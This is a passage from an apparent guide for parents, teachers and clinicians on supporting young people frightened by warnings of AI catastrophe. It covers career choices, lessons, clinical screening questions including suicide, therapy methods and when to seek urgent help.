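Even then, she would have good reason to go if she would enjoy the course and the people, because those years would be worthwhile whatever came after them. The hardest choice to defend would be taking a course she hated only to get a job afterwards. Both of her fears are reasons against that choice, so her father might do more good by asking what she wants to study than by insisting that she go.

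A student may have read that some AI researchers have stopped saving for retirement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told *The Atlantic* that he had. But he has kept working, and an adult can start saving again much more easily than a student can catch up after she stops revising in the spring of her last school year.

Her doubts about jobs deserve a separate conversation. Forecasters' dates for AI that can do most office work differ by more than 20 years. *How to Talk to Young People About AI* (Cummings, 2026) offers four principles for young people choosing a career: reduce stress, follow interests, embrace change and shape transformation. This is professional opinion and rather general, but following her interests is good advice here because it doesn't depend on any forecast. She could also keep the choice open by deferring her place for a year.

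### What teachers can do

Schools should decide whether to use a chatbot in lessons separately from how to help a frightened pupil. The first decision is about privacy, cheating and learning. Klein (2026), in *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse. How Should Schools Respond?*, reported that alarming headlines might lead schools to pause and review the technology more carefully. If a school does withdraw its chatbot in the week of an alarming headline, it should tell pupils why (professional opinion), or some of them will assume that the chatbot was about to hurt them.

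Teachers of older pupils can explain how AI works and why experts differ (professional opinion). PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) suggests asking children how AI products are designed, why companies built them that way and how the products make them feel. A 12-year-old can discuss this without hearing about extinction. In a class of 16-year-olds who already know about the warnings, a teacher could divide the experts' disagreement into smaller questions, such as how capable AI will become and how soon, whether it would pursue goals nobody gave it, and whether people could stop it if it did. Experts who agree on the first question can disagree completely on the last.

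Teachers can expect a lesson about the threat to improve pupils' understanding, but not to cure their fear. Only one study has compared pupils who took a class on nuclear war with pupils who didn't, and it found little difference in their hope or pessimism. Lessons about feelings may do no better. In 2022 Willem Kuyken and colleagues reported a trial of mindfulness lessons with more than 8,000 pupils at 84 British schools. The lessons did no more for pupils' mental health than the schools' usual teaching. A frightened pupil needs a private conversation with someone she trusts, but the rest of the class may need no help.

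Teachers should tell parents in advance about a lesson on AI risk and what it will cover (professional opinion). This would have answered some of the complaints about the nuclear units of the 1980s, and it gives parents a chance to mention that a child has been sleeping badly. Teachers should not recruit pupils to a campaign or present a particular policy as the remedy for their fear (professional opinion), whether they think the danger is nonsense or want a ban.

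Schools should not question whole classes about their fear of extinction or show them frightening material to start a discussion (inferred from studies of the fear of nuclear war). The pupils who wrote "Dear Abby" letters had at least chosen which worries to write about, but classmates then read the letters. If a pupil raises the subject in class, the teacher can give a short, honest answer, offer to talk afterwards and go back to the lesson. Researchers who want to survey pupils need to get parents' consent, start with an open question and have a plan for helping any pupil who needs it.

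### What clinicians should ask

A clinician can take the fear seriously without judging whether it is justified (professional opinion). A therapist who tells a young patient that AI is harmless, or agrees that everyone will die by 2030, is claiming to know more than leading researchers do. The therapist can truthfully say, "I don't know either, and I can see what it's doing to you," and then work with the patient on the fear's effects.

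Some published advice for clients takes a political side. GoodTherapy's *AI Anxiety* draws on rational emotive behaviour therapy, an older relative of cognitive behavioural therapy, and usefully separates healthy concern, which helps people cope, from unhealthy anxiety. But the article also includes the line "We are not stopping this wave." Whether anyone should stop or slow AI is a political question, and a client's wish for a pause is not a symptom.

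Adults should first find out what the young person thinks will happen and how often she has felt afraid of it in the past month. Frequent fear of nuclear war predicted later distress in the Finnish follow-up, which suggests that frequent fear of AI catastrophe is a reason to ask about everything else. Edgington and Nelson add that adults should ask open questions about AI when a young person loses motivation or feels a sense of futility.

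A clinician should then ask about daily life, including how long the child takes to fall asleep, whether she wakes in the night, how many days of school she has missed, and whether she has been eating more or less than usual (professional opinion). Schonfeld also lists headaches, stomach aches, clinginess, irritability and changes in a teenager's use of tobacco, alcohol or drugs as signs that a child is not coping.

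Clinicians should ask about checking separately, because a teenager may see it as keeping informed. They can ask how many times a day she looks for news about AI, what she hopes to find and what happens if she can't look. If checking takes more than an hour a day and she can't stop, she may have obsessive-compulsive disorder, which needs a more specific treatment.

A clinician should also ask about low mood and, directly, about suicide. A 15-year-old who says "We'll all be dead in a few years anyway" may be making a forecast, or she may be depressed and unable to say more plainly that she wants to die. Asking about suicide does not seem to give young people the idea. In 2005 Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported a trial with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State, in which about half answered questions about suicide in a first survey. Two days later, these students were no more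 distressed or suicidal than the others.

### Treatment when the fear could come true

Treatment should aim to reduce the impairment: the lost sleep, the missed school and the hours of checking. Cognitive behavioural therapy is the best-tested choice for anxious children. In a large American trial that John Walkup and colleagues published in 2008, 60 per cent of children who had this therapy alone were much improved after 12 weeks, compared with 24 per cent of those who took a placebo pill. The 488 children in the trial were aged 7 to 17 and had common anxiety disorders, but none was being treated for a fear of AI.

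A therapist can test some of the beliefs that keep the fear going, though not the belief that AI will kill people. Suppose a 15-year-old checks her phone 40 times a day because she thinks she would otherwise miss a warning. Her therapist asks her to write down what will happen if she doesn't check it from Friday evening until Sunday night. She predicts that she will panic all weekend and miss something she needed to know. On Monday they compare the prediction with what happened. Usually the anxiety has risen and then fallen by itself, and the news has contained nothing she could have acted on.

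The therapist can question her certainty in the same way. "We will all die in 2030" goes well beyond what most of the people warning about AI have said, and she can check this by comparing a few of their statements, once. The therapist can then help her return to things she has been avoiding. If she stopped revising because there seemed to be no point, she might start with 20 minutes of one subject. She could also set aside 15 minutes after school for worrying about AI, and put off any midnight worries until then.

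Acceptance and commitment therapy, which Edgington and Nelson recommend, focuses less on whether a thought is accurate. The therapist might ask the girl to say "I'm having the thought that AI will kill us" instead of "AI will kill us", so that she can notice the thought without having to dispute it or act on it. She then practises letting the fear be there while she does something else. They talk about what matters to her, perhaps her little brother or the school orchestra, and she chooses one thing to do about it that week, even if she is still frightened. The therapy has been tested for anxiety in young people, but in fewer and mostly smaller trials than cognitive behavioural therapy.

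The closest test of either method against a realistic danger comes from cancer care. People who have recovered from cancer often fear that it will return, and no doctor can promise them that it won't. In 2017 Phyllis Butow and colleagues reported a trial with 222 adults who had been treated for breast cancer, bowel cancer or melanoma. One group learned to give their worries less attention, to check their bodies at sensible intervals and to plan around what they valued. Their fear fell more than that of a group who learned relaxation. The trial shows that people can become less afraid of a possible danger without being told it won't happen. However, cancer patients can be given real odds and get good news from a scan, while people who fear an AI catastrophe can't.

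Medication can also help a young person with a severe anxiety disorder or depression, whatever the worry is about. In Walkup's trial, 81 per cent of the children who had both therapy and the antidepressant sertraline were much improved. A doctor should weigh the benefit against the side effects and watch closely for suicidal thoughts in the first weeks.

### When to get help, and when it is urgent

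Parents should make an appointment with a doctor, school counsellor or therapist if the fear has disturbed a child's sleep, schoolwork or friendships on most days for about two weeks (professional opinion). They needn't wait the six months that a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder requires. Children often hide distress well, according to Schonfeld, so a change in behaviour matters more than whether the child admits to fear.

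Some signs call for help the same day:

- She talks about killing herself, has made a plan, or has hurt herself.
- She says goodbye to people or gives away things she cares about.
- She believes that an AI is watching her, sending her messages or has chosen her for a mission.
- She has hardly slept for several nights and is agitated or unusually full of energy.
- She has stopped eating or drinking.

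An adult should stay with a suicidal child and put medicines, blades and guns out of her reach. Adults should not leave her with only a chatbot for support, or spend the evening debating whether she is right about AI. In the United States, anyone can call or text 988, the suicide and crisis line, at any hour (WBUR, 2025). In England, people can call 111 and choose the mental health option. If she is in immediate danger, an adult should call 911 in the United States or 999 in Britain.

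### The case against raising the subject

Critics of lessons about nuclear war thought adults were giving children a fear they would not otherwise have had. The argument is at least as strong for AI. A child who has never heard that AI might kill everyone gains little from finding out, since she can do almost nothing about it, and her parents can't make her forget it. No one has shown that talking about the danger lowers anxiety, either.

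Parents should not bring up AI catastrophe with young children who haven't heard the warnings. Harvard Health's *Talking to children about tragedies and scary headlines in the news* accepts that saying nothing is "a viable option" when a child is very young or certain not to hear the news, but says that children who are going to hear about something should hear it from their parents.

Most teenagers have been in that position since the warnings of September 2026, when Axios quoted Hubinger's statement that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". A parent of a 15-year-old with a phone can't keep this from her, and if they say nothing, she will think about it without them. A parent can ask about it without mentioning extinction. Asking "Has anything in the news been bothering you?" lets her bring up the subject if it worries her, without introducing it if it doesn't.

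Gould's trial is mildly encouraging, because even questions about suicide did no harm that the researchers could detect. The comparison isn't close, though, because nearly every teenager already knows about suicide, while some have not heard that AI might cause extinction. It therefore makes sense to begin with the general question and go further only if the teenager does. Some teenagers who had shrugged off the warnings may still think about them more for a few days after a parent asks, but that seems worth accepting to find the ones who have been lying awake.
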